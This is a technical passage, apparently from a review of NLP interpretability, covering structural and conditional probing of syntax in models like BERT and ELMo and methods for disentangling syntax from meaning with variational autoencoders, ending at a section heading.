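Interfering nouns caused errors even in simple sentences. In *The keys to the cabinet are big*, the polar probe tended to link the verb to both "keys" and "cabinet" and miss the link between "cabinet" and "to". For sentences with a single prepositional phrase, the probe produced more wrong trees than right ones, though it did somewhat better with BERT-large than with the GPT-style models.

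The probe did worse when the interfering noun had the same number as the subject, whereas agreement errors are more common when the numbers differ. Hewitt's four examples for BERT-large all had plural nouns after a singular subject, so they were easier for the probe. An ungrammatical verb also led to more errors in the new test, as it does for people. Diego-Simón and colleagues call this resemblance superficial, since people don't misread such simple sentences.

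The closeness of words in a sentence doesn't explain everything the probes find. On ordinary text, the probes recovered links far more accurately than the untrained distances or a baseline that used only distance in the sentence. It is less clear why they fail on longer links. Most links in the training data join neighbouring words, so the probes may have learned to favour neighbours. The models may also encode long links in a way that a linear probe distorts, or may not encode them reliably. Training probes on sentences with many long links would help test the first explanation.

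### Accuracy for each relation

An average over all links can hide large differences between, say, determiners and subjects. Vigneaux and colleagues therefore calculated UUAS separately for each of the 42 relations in their version of the Penn Treebank. The table shows two of the best-scoring and two of the worst-scoring relations, with the linked words in bold. The third column gives the distance within which 90% of the links fall, where 1 means neighbouring words.

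| Relation | Example | 90% of links within | Training links | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed expression | **up to** 40 cookies | 1 | 1,393 | Among the best |
| Passive auxiliary | The cat **was chased** | 2 | 7,448 | Among the best |
| Loosely joined clauses | I **learned** my lesson: don't **forget** to set the timer | 17 | 1,643 | Among the worst |
| Adverbial clause | the cookies **burned** because I **forgot** them in the oven | 17 | 6,210 | Among the worst |

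Frequency doesn't explain the ranking. The probe finds adverbial clauses far less often than fixed expressions, though adverbial clauses are over four times as common in the training data. It did better on objects and other complements than on subjects, which also tend to be farther from the verb. 90% of direct objects are within four words of the verb, compared with seven words for active subjects and twelve for passive ones. A good overall UUAS is therefore a poor guide to how well a probe finds subjects.

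Averaged over relations, accuracy fell steeply over the first few words of distance and then levelled off. Vigneaux and colleagues modelled this for each relation at each layer as

accuracy at distance δ = a + b ln δ

where a is the accuracy for neighbouring words and b, usually negative, sets how fast it falls. Each doubling of the distance then costs the same number of points. The fit varied a good deal. It explained a median of 78% of the variance in BERT-base and 59% in DeBERTa, a later model of the same kind. It worked almost perfectly for negation and auxiliaries. But for clauses that serve as complements, as in *I think he needs cookies*, accuracy hardly fell with distance at all, so the probe can't have found those links by looking for nearby words.

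The variety of a relation's heads also mattered. Ordinary entropy would treat "eat" and "devour" as no more alike than "eat" and "Tuesday", so Vigneaux and colleagues used a version that takes similarity into account:

H = −Σₓ p(x) log₂ Σᵧ Z(x, y) p(y)

Here p(x) is the share of the relation's links that have x as their head, and Z(x, y) is the similarity, from 0 to 1, of the fixed word vectors for x and y. Suppose a relation has two equally common heads. If their similarity is 0, the inner sum is 0.5 for each and H is 1 bit. If their similarity is 0.9, the inner sum is 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95 for each and H is about 0.07 bits.

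A regression across the 42 relations in BERT-base gave

accuracy ≈ 1.045 − 0.082H − 0.252m + 0.163s

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the log distance. The three predictors explained 74% of the variance between relations. At equal distances, each extra bit of variety among the heads went with a loss of about eight percentage points. Variety among the dependents had no comparable effect. All three coefficients had the same sign in all five models, although the effect of s was not statistically significant in one of them.

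If hidden states encoded "object of" as an abstract relation, it shouldn't matter which verbs the objects belong to. Vigneaux and colleagues therefore interpret the effect of head variety as a limit on how abstract the models' syntax is. The limit may instead be in the probe, since a single matrix B has to fit every head, and varied heads may be harder to fit.

### A model trained on shuffled sentences

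Vigneaux and colleagues also checked whether these patterns came from the treebank or their scoring method. They repeated the analysis on a RoBERTa model that Sinha, Jia and colleagues had trained on sentences with the words in random order, described in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (2021). Such a model can learn which words occur together but has little chance to learn English word order.

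Accuracy no longer changed much with distance, and the effect of head variety reversed. The best UUAS was 9.3, compared with 81.5 for BERT-base. The original results therefore cannot have come from the trees or the scoring method alone.

The UUAS of 9.3 is surprisingly low, however. A random tree over 20 words contains any given link with probability 2/20, so the probe did no better than guessing. Linking neighbouring words recovers almost half of the links in this treebank. Sinha and colleagues had also recovered far more from the shuffled model, using probes with components from a dependency parser. The table gives the percentage of words assigned the right head in the Penn Treebank, and accuracy on the agreement sentences of Linzen and colleagues, where guessing would score 50.

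| Training text for RoBERTa | Right head, linear probe | Right head, MLP probe | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal sentences | 66.5 | 87.0 | 91.2 |
| Sentences with shuffled words | 57.2 | 79.4 | 59.0 |
| Words drawn at random by frequency | 57.3 | 80.1 | 65.4 |

The third model was trained only on random strings of words and names, yet an MLP probe found the right head for 80% of words. The test sentences had their normal word order, so the hidden states could still encode which words were present and where, and the probe could learn to parse from that. The agreement test uses no trained probe, and it separates the normal model from the others much more clearly. Sinha and colleagues concluded that such tests reveal syntactic failures that trained probes miss.

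Shuffling doesn't remove all information about word order. In *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) trained a linear classifier to tell which of two words came first in a normal sentence. With 10,000 training examples, its accuracy was 80% on normal RoBERTa, 72% on a RoBERTa trained on shuffled text, and 50% on a model with no position information. One reason is that Sinha and colleagues shuffled whole words before splitting them into tokens. The pieces of a long word stayed together and in order, so learning which positions are adjacent was still useful in training.

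When Ravishankar and colleagues probed for dependency links, the shuffled model came closest to the normal one on links between neighbouring words. A structural probe should be able to find at least some of those links, so it is odd that Vigneaux and colleagues' probe found almost none. Their control shows that the effects of distance and head variety vanish when the probe fails completely, but it doesn't measure how much of a tree a probe can recover from word co-occurrence alone.

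### Conditional probing

Researchers can also leave the sentences alone and correct for a confound statistically. The usual method is to train one probe on the hidden states R and another on a baseline B, such as fixed word vectors, and subtract:

Perf(R) − Perf(B)

where Perf is a probe's performance. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, point out that this can go badly wrong when R and B contain different information. Suppose the word alone gives the correct tag for 90 words out of 100, and the hidden states encode only the tags of the other ten. The subtraction gives 10 − 90 = −80, as if the hidden states were useless, although they supply exactly what the words can't.

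Conditional probing gives the baseline to both probes:

Perf([B; R]) − Perf([B; 0])

The brackets mean that the probe receives the two vectors joined together, and 0 is a vector of zeros that keeps the input the same size. In the example, this gives 100 − 90 = 10. If performance is measured in bits, the result estimates the conditional version of Xu and colleagues' usable information,

I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, R)

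which is how much the hidden states reduce a probe's uncertainty about the label Y once it already has the baseline.

Hewitt and colleagues used linear probes, with each model's context-free word vectors as the baseline. The table gives the results for ELMo in bits.

| Property | Subtraction, layer 1 | Subtraction, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
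| Dependency relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |

Context adds far more information about a word's dependency relation than about its part of speech, which the word itself mostly determines. Under conditional probing, the difference between the layers for part of speech also halves. This supports Hewitt and Liang's suggestion that the first layer benefits from making words easier to identify. In RoBERTa, ordinary probing suggested that part-of-speech information fades in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that the information already available from the word fades, while the information that depends on context persists much deeper into the network. A layer-by-layer ranking can therefore reflect how networks discard word identity as well as how they build up syntax.

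The correction accounts only for information in the baseline. Hewitt and colleagues conditioned only on the word itself, so some of the remaining information about dependency relations may come from nearby words, as it did in edge probing. A researcher could add neighbouring words or sentence position to the baseline, but must identify each confound first.

### Predicting hidden states from features

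Conditional probing still measures how well a probe predicts one label, so it can't easily compare the importance of different properties. A property can also be decodable while accounting for very little of the hidden state. Shen and colleagues reverse the prediction. Their encoding probe starts from a list of features and uses linear regression to reconstruct the hidden states. They score it by unexplained variance,

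UV = SS_res / SS_tot = 1 − R²

where SS_res is the total squared error of the reconstruction, SS_tot is the total squared deviation of the hidden states from their mean, and R² is the share of variance explained. To find what syntax adds, they remove the syntactic features, fit the regression again, and calculate

UV(all features except syntax) − UV(all features)

If word vectors already explained everything that the syntactic features do, the difference would be about zero.

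For BERT-base, the lexical features were fixed 100-dimensional word vectors. An automatic parser supplied the syntactic features, which included part of speech, dependency relation and depth in the tree. Removing either group raised the unexplained variance, but removing the lexical features raised it more. Shen and colleagues concluded that syntax and vocabulary each contribute independently, so word identity can't fully explain why syntax is decodable from BERT.

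This conclusion depends heavily on the choice of features. The syntactic group included the word's position in the sentence and the sentence's length, neither of which is syntax. BERT receives position information as input, so these two features could account for some of the syntactic group's contribution. The word vectors are also an imperfect stand-in for word identity. A linear classifier predicted part of speech from them correctly only 63% of the time, so a part-of-speech tag may add information about the word that the vectors lack. Removing position and length from the syntactic group, and using a separate feature for each word, would make the test stricter.

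The larger lexical contribution also does not show that vocabulary matters more to BERT than syntax, since it may partly reflect the size of the word vectors. Shen and colleagues tested the effect of size on a speech model by compressing these vectors. The lexical features kept about 57% of their contribution when the vectors were cut from 100 dimensions to 25, and about 29% when they were cut to 10. They advise caution in ranking different kinds of feature and have more confidence in comparing the same features across models.

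Neither method can show that a model uses the syntax or the confound. Both studies also leave out confounds that are harder to measure than word identity, such as semantic roles, so a probe for subjects could still succeed largely by detecting agents.

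## What disentanglement means and when it is possible

A probe takes a network's hidden states as they are, so if the states mix subjects with agents, the probe may confuse the two. Disentanglement means training a representation to keep such properties in separate parts of the vector. Most of the theory comes from work on images, where the properties are easier to specify.

The usual assumption is that a few factors of variation generate the data:

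x = g(v₁, …, v_K)

Here each v is a factor, g is the process that turns factors into data, and x is the result. *β-VAE* (Higgins, Matthey and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a program that picks a shape, a colour and a size independently, then draws the result, such as a small green apple. An encoder then turns x into a vector r(x). The representation is disentangled if changing one factor while holding the others fixed changes only one part of r(x). Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) note in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no formal definition is widely accepted. One point of disagreement is what counts as a "part".

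### Decodable, separate and aligned factors

Three different claims often go under the same name:

- A factor is decodable if some probe can predict it from the whole vector.
- A factor has its own subspace if changing it moves the vector only in directions that no other factor uses.
- A factor has its own coordinate if a single number in the vector changes with that factor and with nothing else.

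Suppose four sentences differ in number and tense, where v₁ is −1 for singular and +1 for plural, and v₂ is −1 for present and +1 for past. Suppose also that the encoder represents each sentence as r = (v₁ + v₂, v₁ − v₂).

| Sentence | Number v₁ | Tense v₂ | r₁ | r₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dog barks | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| The dog barked | −1 | +1 | 0 | −2 |
| The dogs bark | +1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
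| The dogs barked | +1 | +1 | 2 | 0 |

Number is perfectly decodable, since v₁ = (r₁ + r₂)/2, but neither coordinate encodes number alone. For example, r₁ is 0 for both "the dog barked" and "the dogs bark". Number still has its own subspace, because making the subject plural always adds (2, 2), which is at right angles to the (2, −2) added by changing present to past. Limisiewicz and Mareček found a similar arrangement in BERT-large, where syntactic distance and WordNet distance used separate axes only after a learned rotation.

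A factor can also be decodable without having its own subspace. If the encoder numbered the four sentences 0 to 3 and stored that index in one coordinate, a probe could recover both grammatical number and tense, but changing either one would move the vector along the same line.

Requiring one coordinate per factor is sometimes too strict. The angle of a rotating object returns to its starting point after a full turn, so representing it smoothly requires a circle, which takes two coordinates. *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (2018) therefore allows a factor's subspace to have one or more dimensions. *Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement* (2020) writes the representation space as a sum of subspaces, Z = Z₁ ⊕ … ⊕ Z_K, where each kind of change in the world acts on only one subspace.

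### A disentanglement score

The mutual information gap (MIG), which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2018, tests for a single coordinate per factor. For each factor, it finds the two coordinates that carry the most information about it, and takes the difference:

MIG = (1/K) Σₖ [I(r_a; vₖ) − I(r_b; vₖ)] / H(vₖ)

Here r_a is the most informative coordinate for factor vₖ, and r_b is the second most informative. Dividing by the entropy H(vₖ) keeps the score between 0 and 1. When the four sentences are equally common, the score gives odd results.

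| Representation | Own subspace? | Own coordinate? | MIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| (number, tense) | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| (number + tense, number − tense) | Yes | No | 0 |
| (sentence number from 0 to 3, always 0) | No | No | 1 |

In the second row, each coordinate carries half a bit about each factor, so the gap is zero. In the third, one coordinate carries all the information about both factors, and MIG doesn't penalise this.

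The same problem shows up in experiments. Zhang, Prokhorov and Shareghi (2021), in *Unsupervised Representation Disentanglement of Text*, constructed ideal representations of four factors by hand. MIG was 81.05 out of 100 with one coordinate per factor, but 5.73 with two. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, compared two image models that looked about equally disentangled. The first had the higher MIG, 0.66 against 0.33, but the lower score, 0.77 against 0.94, on a metric that penalises coordinates for carrying several factors.

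### The variational autoencoder

An autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses an input x into a short latent vector z, and a decoder, which is trained to reconstruct x from z. This training does not ensure that the points between latent vectors are meaningful. *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space* (Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues, 2015) decoded points between the latent vectors of two sentences and got strings such as "horses are to buy any groceries".

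Kingma and Welling introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE) in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013). Its encoder gives each input a small cloud of codes, q(z | x), usually a Gaussian with a mean and a variance for each coordinate. Training maximises

E_q(z|x)[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The first term rewards reconstruction. It is the log probability that the decoder gives to the original input, averaged over codes drawn from the cloud. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the cloud is from a fixed prior p(z). The prior is normally a standard Gaussian, whose coordinates are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. For a coordinate with mean μ and variance σ², the penalty is

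½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

This term is zero when μ = 0 and σ² = 1, and it grows as the cloud moves away from the origin or shrinks. Without it, the encoder would shrink every cloud almost to a point, and the model would behave like an ordinary autoencoder. The full objective is a lower bound on log p(x), so raising it tends to improve the model's fit to the data.

Higgins and colleagues changed one thing in their β-VAE, multiplying the penalty by a number β:

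E_q(z|x)[log p(x | z)] − β KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

They expected β > 1 to separate the factors. The reason is clearest if the penalty is averaged over the data, which splits it into two parts:

I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

where q(z) is the distribution of codes over the whole dataset. The mutual information I(x; z) makes the model pay for everything the code says about the input, which favours an efficient code. The other part pushes the codes towards the prior, and so towards independent coordinates. If independent factors generated the data, giving each factor its own coordinate would be one way to satisfy both demands.

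Higgins and colleagues tested this on 737,280 images of hearts, ovals and squares that varied in position, size and rotation. To score a model, they took pairs of images that shared one factor and differed at random in the others, then averaged the differences between each pair's codes. Coordinates for the shared factor should barely differ, so a linear classifier should be able to identify that factor. The classifier's accuracy was 61.58% for the VAE and 99.23% for a β-VAE with β = 4. The heavier penalty often made reconstructions blurrier, and too heavy a penalty left too little capacity to separate the factors.

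They also pointed out that independent coordinates need not line up with the factors.

### The impossibility theorem

Locatello and colleagues turned this gap into a theorem. It has three premises:

1. There are at least two factors, which are continuous and independent of one another.
2. The learner sees only the data x. It has no labels and doesn't know which examples share a factor.
3. Nothing restricts the process that turns factors into data.

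Under these premises, infinitely many one-to-one functions f give f(z) exactly the same distribution as the factors z, even though every coordinate of f(z) depends on every factor. A model that generates data from z and one that generates it from f(z) can therefore produce the same distribution of data. A representation that is disentangled for one model is entangled for the other, and no amount of data will show which model is correct.

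Two Gaussian factors are enough to see why. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and rotate them by 45 degrees:

u₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2
u₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

Each new coordinate has variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Since uncorrelated coordinates of a joint Gaussian are independent, (u₁, u₂) has the same distribution as (z₁, z₂). If the first model's decoder computes g(z₁, z₂), a second decoder can undo the rotation before applying g:

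g((u₁ + u₂)/√2, (u₂ − u₁)/√2) = g(z₁, z₂)

The two models fit any dataset equally well, but in the second, changing z₁ alters both coordinates. For factors that aren't Gaussian, the proof transforms each one into a standard Gaussian, rotates them, and then reverses the transformations.

A larger β doesn't solve this by itself, because rotating the codes changes neither I(x; z) nor the distance between q(z) and the prior. Any preference for the unrotated model must come from elsewhere, such as the usual restriction that the encoder's distribution for each input lines up with the coordinate axes. Locatello and colleagues therefore concluded that disentanglement needs assumptions about both the models and the data, not that it is impossible in practice.

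### Twelve thousand image models

Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models to find out how well the existing methods worked in practice. They used six methods based on VAEs, seven image datasets, six penalty strengths for each method and 50 random seeds for each setting.

The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. A run with a poor setting often scored higher than one with a good setting because of its seed. The researchers could not reliably identify the good runs without labels, since neither reconstruction error nor the KL penalty reliably predicted the scores. Settings chosen using one dataset and one score matched or beat random settings 54.9% of the time when tested on another dataset with another score.

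They also found no reliable evidence that models with higher scores needed fewer examples to learn a later task. They advised caution about this result because few of the models were well disentangled.

### What makes the factors recoverable

Factors are identifiable if the available data determine them, apart from harmless changes such as their order. Making them identifiable requires dropping at least one of the theorem's premises.

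One option is to show the learner pairs of examples that share a factor. Suppose each pair has the same z₁ but different values of z₂. One coordinate of the original model then stays the same within every pair, while both coordinates of the rotated model change because both depend on z₂. A learner that looks for a stable coordinate can therefore reject the rotation. Some text systems use paraphrases as the pairs to separate meaning from syntax.

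Labels can serve the same purpose. If each sentence is labeled with its tense, training can require one part of the code to change with tense and the other parts not to. Locatello and colleagues also suggest using the order of observations in time, or letting the learner act on its surroundings and observe what changes.

The remaining option is to assume some structure. Linear independent component analysis assumes that the data are a linear mixture of independent factors that aren't Gaussian. For example, two independent factors spread evenly between −1 and 1 fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, where a point in the right-hand corner must be at middle height. The coordinates are no longer independent, so the learner can detect the rotation. This does not generally work for non-linear mixtures. Other methods build in different assumptions. *Interpretable Sentence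 Representation with Variational Autoencoders and Attention* (Felhi, 2023) builds them into the architecture to separate syntactic roles, while sparse autoencoders favor sparse codes.

### Why text is harder

Higgins and colleagues knew all the factors in the images of shapes because they had written the program that drew them. They also made neighbouring values of each factor produce nearly identical images. Words are discrete, so no sentence lies between one with "barks" and one with "barked". The theorem doesn't strictly cover discrete factors such as number and tense, but a similar ambiguity remains. If number and tense are independent and evenly split, then so are number and the product v₁v₂, which indicates whether the two values match. A model could encode that product instead of tense and still reproduce the data.

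It is also unclear what the factors of a sentence are. Zhang and colleagues note that researchers still debate how syntax, meaning and word choice combine to produce language. Some candidate factors, such as the choice of adjective, are missing from many sentences. Others depend on one another, since the verb limits what its object can be.

The third difficulty is posterior collapse, in which the encoder gives every input the same distribution, equal to the prior, and the decoder does not use z. Storing information in z increases the KL penalty, so it lowers the total loss only if it reduces the reconstruction loss by more. Early image decoders predicted each pixel separately and needed z to make the pixels consistent with each other. A text decoder normally predicts each word from the words before it, so it can do well without z.

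Bowman and colleagues found that nearly all their sentence VAEs collapsed unless they intervened. Their two remedies were to raise the weight of the KL penalty gradually from 0 to 1 during training and to hide some of the previous words from the decoder. Even then, their VAE on the Penn Treebank had a KL term of only 2 out of a total loss of 101, and an ordinary language model did slightly better, at 100. The latent code was useful mainly when the decoder had little other information. When they hid all the previous words, the KL term rose to 15, and the VAE had a loss of 125, compared with 135 for an equally restricted language model.

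The β-VAE uses a heavier KL penalty to encourage disentanglement, but with text a heavier penalty also makes collapse more likely. Zhang and colleagues trained VAEs on artificial sentences about a person's name, occupation, city and year. The plain VAE collapsed, with a KL term of 0.02. They avoided collapse by setting β below 1, whereas for images it is set above 1. At β = 0.2, however, the model used only one of its four coordinates, so it could not have represented each of the four factors in a separate coordinate. Differences between methods were again small compared with those between random seeds.

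Better training may not always prevent posterior collapse. In *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed that collapse sets in when the decoder's assumed noise exceeds the variance of the data in every direction. Text decoders assign probabilities to words and have no such noise setting, so this threshold doesn't transfer to them directly. *Autoregressivity in the Latent Space of a GP-VAE Language Model* (2025) takes the more drastic step of hiding the previous words from the decoder, so the latent variables have to carry all the sequential structure.

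Pretrained language models haven't removed these difficulties. In *LangVAE and LangSpace*, Carvalho, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built VAEs from models with up to seven billion parameters, and still varied the KL weight during training to prevent collapse. The 24 versions they tested scored between 0.43 and 0.62 on the metric Higgins and colleagues introduced, though on natural sentences instead of the simple shapes used in that earlier work. In half the versions, the encoder also received semantic role labels, which did not consistently improve disentanglement. The labels were only an extra input, so the model did not have to reserve any part of its code for them.

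## Separating syntax from meaning

To separate syntax from meaning, researchers can train a model on pairs of sentences that share one and differ in the other. For example, *The dog chased the cat* has nearly the same meaning as *The cat was chased by the dog* but a different structure. It has the same structure as *The nurse opened the window* but a different meaning.

### Two variables for each sentence

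Chen, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *A Multi-Task Approach for Disentangling Syntax and Semantics in Sentence Representations*, built a VAE with two latent variables of 50 numbers each, y for meaning and z for syntax. They trained it on half a million pairs of machine-generated English paraphrases, and added three losses to the usual objective:

- **Paraphrase reconstruction.** The model swaps the meaning variables of two paraphrases, x₁ and x₂, and still has to reconstruct both sentences, x₁ from (y₂, z₁) and x₂ from (y₁, z₂). This pushes whatever differs between them into z.
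- **Paraphrase discrimination.** The meaning variables of paraphrases must be more similar than those of unrelated sentences by a margin δ. For an unrelated sentence with meaning variable n, the loss is max(0, δ − cos(y₁, y₂) + cos(y₁, n)), plus the same term for x₂.
- **Word position.** A small network receives z and the vector of one word, and has to predict where in the sentence the word stands. This pushes word order into z.

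If the separation works, each variable should do well on its own task and badly on the other's. To test meaning, the researchers correlated the similarity of two sentences' variables with standard ratings of how alike the sentences are. To test syntax, they found each test sentence's nearest neighbour of the same length in a large tagged collection and copied the neighbour's part-of-speech tags. The table gives the correlation (times 100) and the percentage of correct tags.

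| Model | Meaning, from y | Meaning, from z | Tags, from y | Tags, from z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra losses | 45.5 | 40.8 | 21.1 | 21.0 |
| All three losses | 72.3 | 20.1 | 21.4 | 25.5 |
| All three, with recurrent networks | 72.9 | 11.3 | 21.4 | 35.7 |

Without the extra losses, the two variables were almost interchangeable. The word-position loss alone, which uses no paraphrases, widened the gap between their meaning scores from 4.7 points to 23.4. But the losses removed unwanted information from only one of the variables. Meaning scores from z fell sharply, while tagging accuracy from y didn't fall and stayed well above the 12.9% for a randomly chosen sentence.

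For *you're gonna save her life*, the nearest sentence by meaning was *you will save her*, and the nearest by syntax was *you're gonna give a speech*. The syntactic match also starts with *you're gonna*, so z may partly encode stock phrases.

The encoder for y averages word vectors, even in the recurrent version. *The dog chased the cat* and *The cat chased the dog* therefore have the same y, and only z can encode who chased whom. Although y is meant to represent meaning, what it captures is closer to vocabulary. Chen and colleagues claimed only that their losses push each variable towards either syntax or meaning, not that the two can be entirely separated.

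### Predicting a parse and defeating an adversary

Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Sentences from Disentangled Syntactic and Semantic Spaces*, used parse trees instead of paraphrases. Their syntactic variable has to predict the sentence's tree, written out as a sequence. For *This is an interesting idea.* the sequence is

S NP PRP /NP VP VBZ NP DT JJ NN /NP /VP . /S

where S, NP and VP open a sentence, noun phrase and verb phrase, a slash closes one, and the other symbols are part-of-speech tags and the full stop. The semantic variable has to predict which words the sentence contains, in no particular order.

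These losses put the right information into each variable but don't keep the wrong information out. For that, the researchers trained adversaries, extra networks that try to predict the words from the syntactic variable and the tree from the semantic one. The VAE then learns to make them fail. For words, it minimises

Σ_w t_w log p_adv(w | z_syn)

where t_w is the share of the sentence made up by word w, and p_adv is the probability the adversary gives it. The two sides train in turn.

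Even if the two variables were perfectly separated in this way, a decoder given the words could often rebuild the sentence by putting them in a plausible order, without using the syntactic variable. Bao and colleagues therefore added two more adversaries, each trained to reconstruct the whole sentence from one variable alone.

To test the result, they combined the syntactic variable of one sentence with the semantic variable of another. Given the syntax of *There is an apple on the table* and the meaning of *The airplane is in the sky*, the model produced *There is a airplane in the sky*. Across 1,000 pairs, they measured how much closer the output was to the intended source than to the other sentence. They used word overlap (BLEU, from 0 to 100) for meaning and the edit distance between parse trees for syntax.

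| Model | Advantage in word overlap | Advantage in tree distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VAE, averaging the two codes | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Word and tree losses, with adversaries | 5.9 | 24.7 |
| The same, with reconstruction adversaries | 7.6 | 30.9 |

The full model clearly transfers some syntax, but its outputs were still at an average tree distance of 131 from the sentence whose syntax they should have copied, compared with 162 from the other sentence. Transfer also worked less well between incompatible sentences, such as a very short one and a very long one. And when an adversary fails to find information, another network might still find it, as is also true of probes.

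Korbak (2020), in *Where Syntax Ends and Semantics Begin*, objects that losses of this kind reduce syntax to word order and meaning to a bag of words. That suits English better than Polish, which relies on case endings. The objection matters even for English, because *The dog chased the cat* and *The cat chased the dog* contain the same words and have the same tree once the words are removed, so neither of Bao and colleagues' prediction losses distinguishes them. The model has to store who chased whom somewhere to reconstruct the sentence, but these losses don't determine where.

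### Distilling structure from existing hidden states

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Distillation of Syntactic Information from Contextualized Word Representations*, left the original network unchanged and learned a linear map that keeps structure and discards word meaning. They used BERT to generate sentences with the same structure:

1. They took a Wikipedia sentence, such as *When a train ticket is purchased, a contract is established*.
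2. They hid the first content word and picked at random from BERT's 30 most probable replacements, keeping the part of speech the same.
3. They inserted the replacement and moved on to the next content word, so that each choice depended on the earlier ones. Most function words stayed as they were.

Six passes produced six new sentences, including *When a winning bid is announced, a winner is created*. The procedure needs no parse trees, and dropping the part-of-speech filter made little difference. Some of the sentences it produces are poor, such as *we're not getting to detroit wants the boat paid*, a variant of *we're not proposing to give rollbackers the reviewer right*.

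The map f turns ELMo's 2,048 numbers per word into 75. Training works on pairs of words, which it represents by the difference f(x) − f(y). An anchor pair A and a positive pair P come from the same two positions in two sentences of one group. A negative pair N comes from another group, and is the pair in the batch that most resembles A. The triplet loss is

exp(d(A, P)) / [exp(d(A, P)) + exp(d(A, N))]

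where d is the cosine distance. The loss is 0.5 when P and N are equally far from A. If training moves P to a distance of 0.2 and N to a distance of 1, it falls to about 0.31.

To see what information the map had preserved, the researchers found the nearest neighbour of each of 400,000 content words in other sentences. The transformation reduced the share of neighbours that were the same word from 73.6% to 28.4% and raised the share with the same dependency relation from 58.0% to 69.9%. For "projectile", the subject of *an impacting projectile goes into an ice-rich layer*, the nearest neighbour had been "projectile" as an object. After the transformation it was "weapon", the subject of *a linear implosion weapon needs more material*.

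When the researchers divided the words into 80 clusters, the map also raised the average share of words with their cluster's most common relation from 36.4% to 48.0%. With a map trained on an ELMo with random weights, neighbours had the same relation only 46.1% of the time, less often than with ELMo's original vectors, so the triplet loss didn't create the structure by itself.

A representation with less irrelevant information should also help a parser learn from few examples. The table shows the percentage of words for which the parser predicted the right head and label after training on 50 to 500 sentences.

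| Parser input | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct part-of-speech tags only | 60 | 65 | 71 | 75 |
| ELMo | 52 | 64 | 75 | 82 |
| ELMo, reduced to 75 numbers during parser training | 55 | 65 | 75 | 82 |
| ELMo, after the syntactic map | 61 | 70 | 76 | 83 |

With 50 sentences, the map improved on ELMo by nine points but on part-of-speech tags by only one. With 100 sentences, it beat every alternative by at least five points, which is better evidence that it captures more than parts of speech. With 500 sentences, its advantage over ELMo shrank to one point. When the researchers ignored labels, the learned reduction was almost as good as the map with 50 sentences (68% against 69%), so much of the gain in finding heads comes from having fewer numbers to fit.

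### Separation through attention

Felhi, Le Roux and Seddah (2022), in *Exploiting Inductive Bias in Transformers for Unsupervised Disentanglement of Syntax and Semantics*, used neither paraphrases nor parses. Their model, QKVAE, relies on the way attention works. Attention compares a query, which represents what a position needs, with a set of keys. The matches give weights, and the result is a weighted average of the values attached to those keys:

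Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ)V

The softmax makes the weights in each row positive and scales them to sum to 1. The keys therefore determine which information the decoder selects, and the values supply that information. QKVAE derives the keys from a syntactic variable and the values from four content vectors. Its predecessor, ADVAE, had only the content vectors.

Felhi and colleagues illustrate the idea with four values, *child*, *to wear*, *cloak* and *winter*. Keys that mark the first three as subject, verb and object, and leave *winter* unused, would give *A child wears a cloak*. Keys that mark the four as agent, verb, passive subject and object of a preposition would give *A cloak is worn, in winter, by a child*. Real keys are continuous vectors and need not correspond to these roles so neatly.

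The architecture alone wasn't quite enough to separate syntax from meaning. In early experiments, the model stored almost everything in the content vectors. The researchers fixed this by raising the KL penalty on those vectors before raising it on the syntactic variable.

They compared QKVAE with two supervised systems, a later version of Chen and colleagues' VGVAE and a paraphrase generator called SynPG. Each test sentence came with a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence of similar structure. The table shows how often each variable placed the test sentence closer to its paraphrase than to the unrelated sentence. The meaning variable should score near 100 and the syntactic variable near 0.

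| Model | Extra training information | Meaning variable | Syntactic variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGVAE | Paraphrases and part-of-speech tags | 99.9 | 14.8 |
| SynPG | Parse trees | 93.4 | 26.5 |
| QKVAE | None | 89.2 | 26.4 |

The high scores for meaning are weak evidence that syntax and meaning are separated, because Optimus, a VAE with an undivided code, scored 91.8. The scores for the syntactic variables are more informative, and on these QKVAE matches SynPG without using parse trees.

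QKVAE was much worse at carrying meaning into new sentences. When the researchers combined the syntax of one sentence with the meaning of another, the output's similarity to the meaning source was 0.35 for QKVAE, 0.58 for VGVAE and 0.87 for SynPG. Unrelated sentences scored 0.14. For example, *they took the lunch boxes?* became *have you heard of some lunch?* QKVAE copied syntax better than it copied meaning, matching the top levels of the source's parse tree 68% of the time, compared with 74% for SynPG and 86% for VGVAE. VGVAE needed more than 50,000 labelled examples to beat QKVAE on both syntax and meaning.

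### Separate encoders and what still leaks

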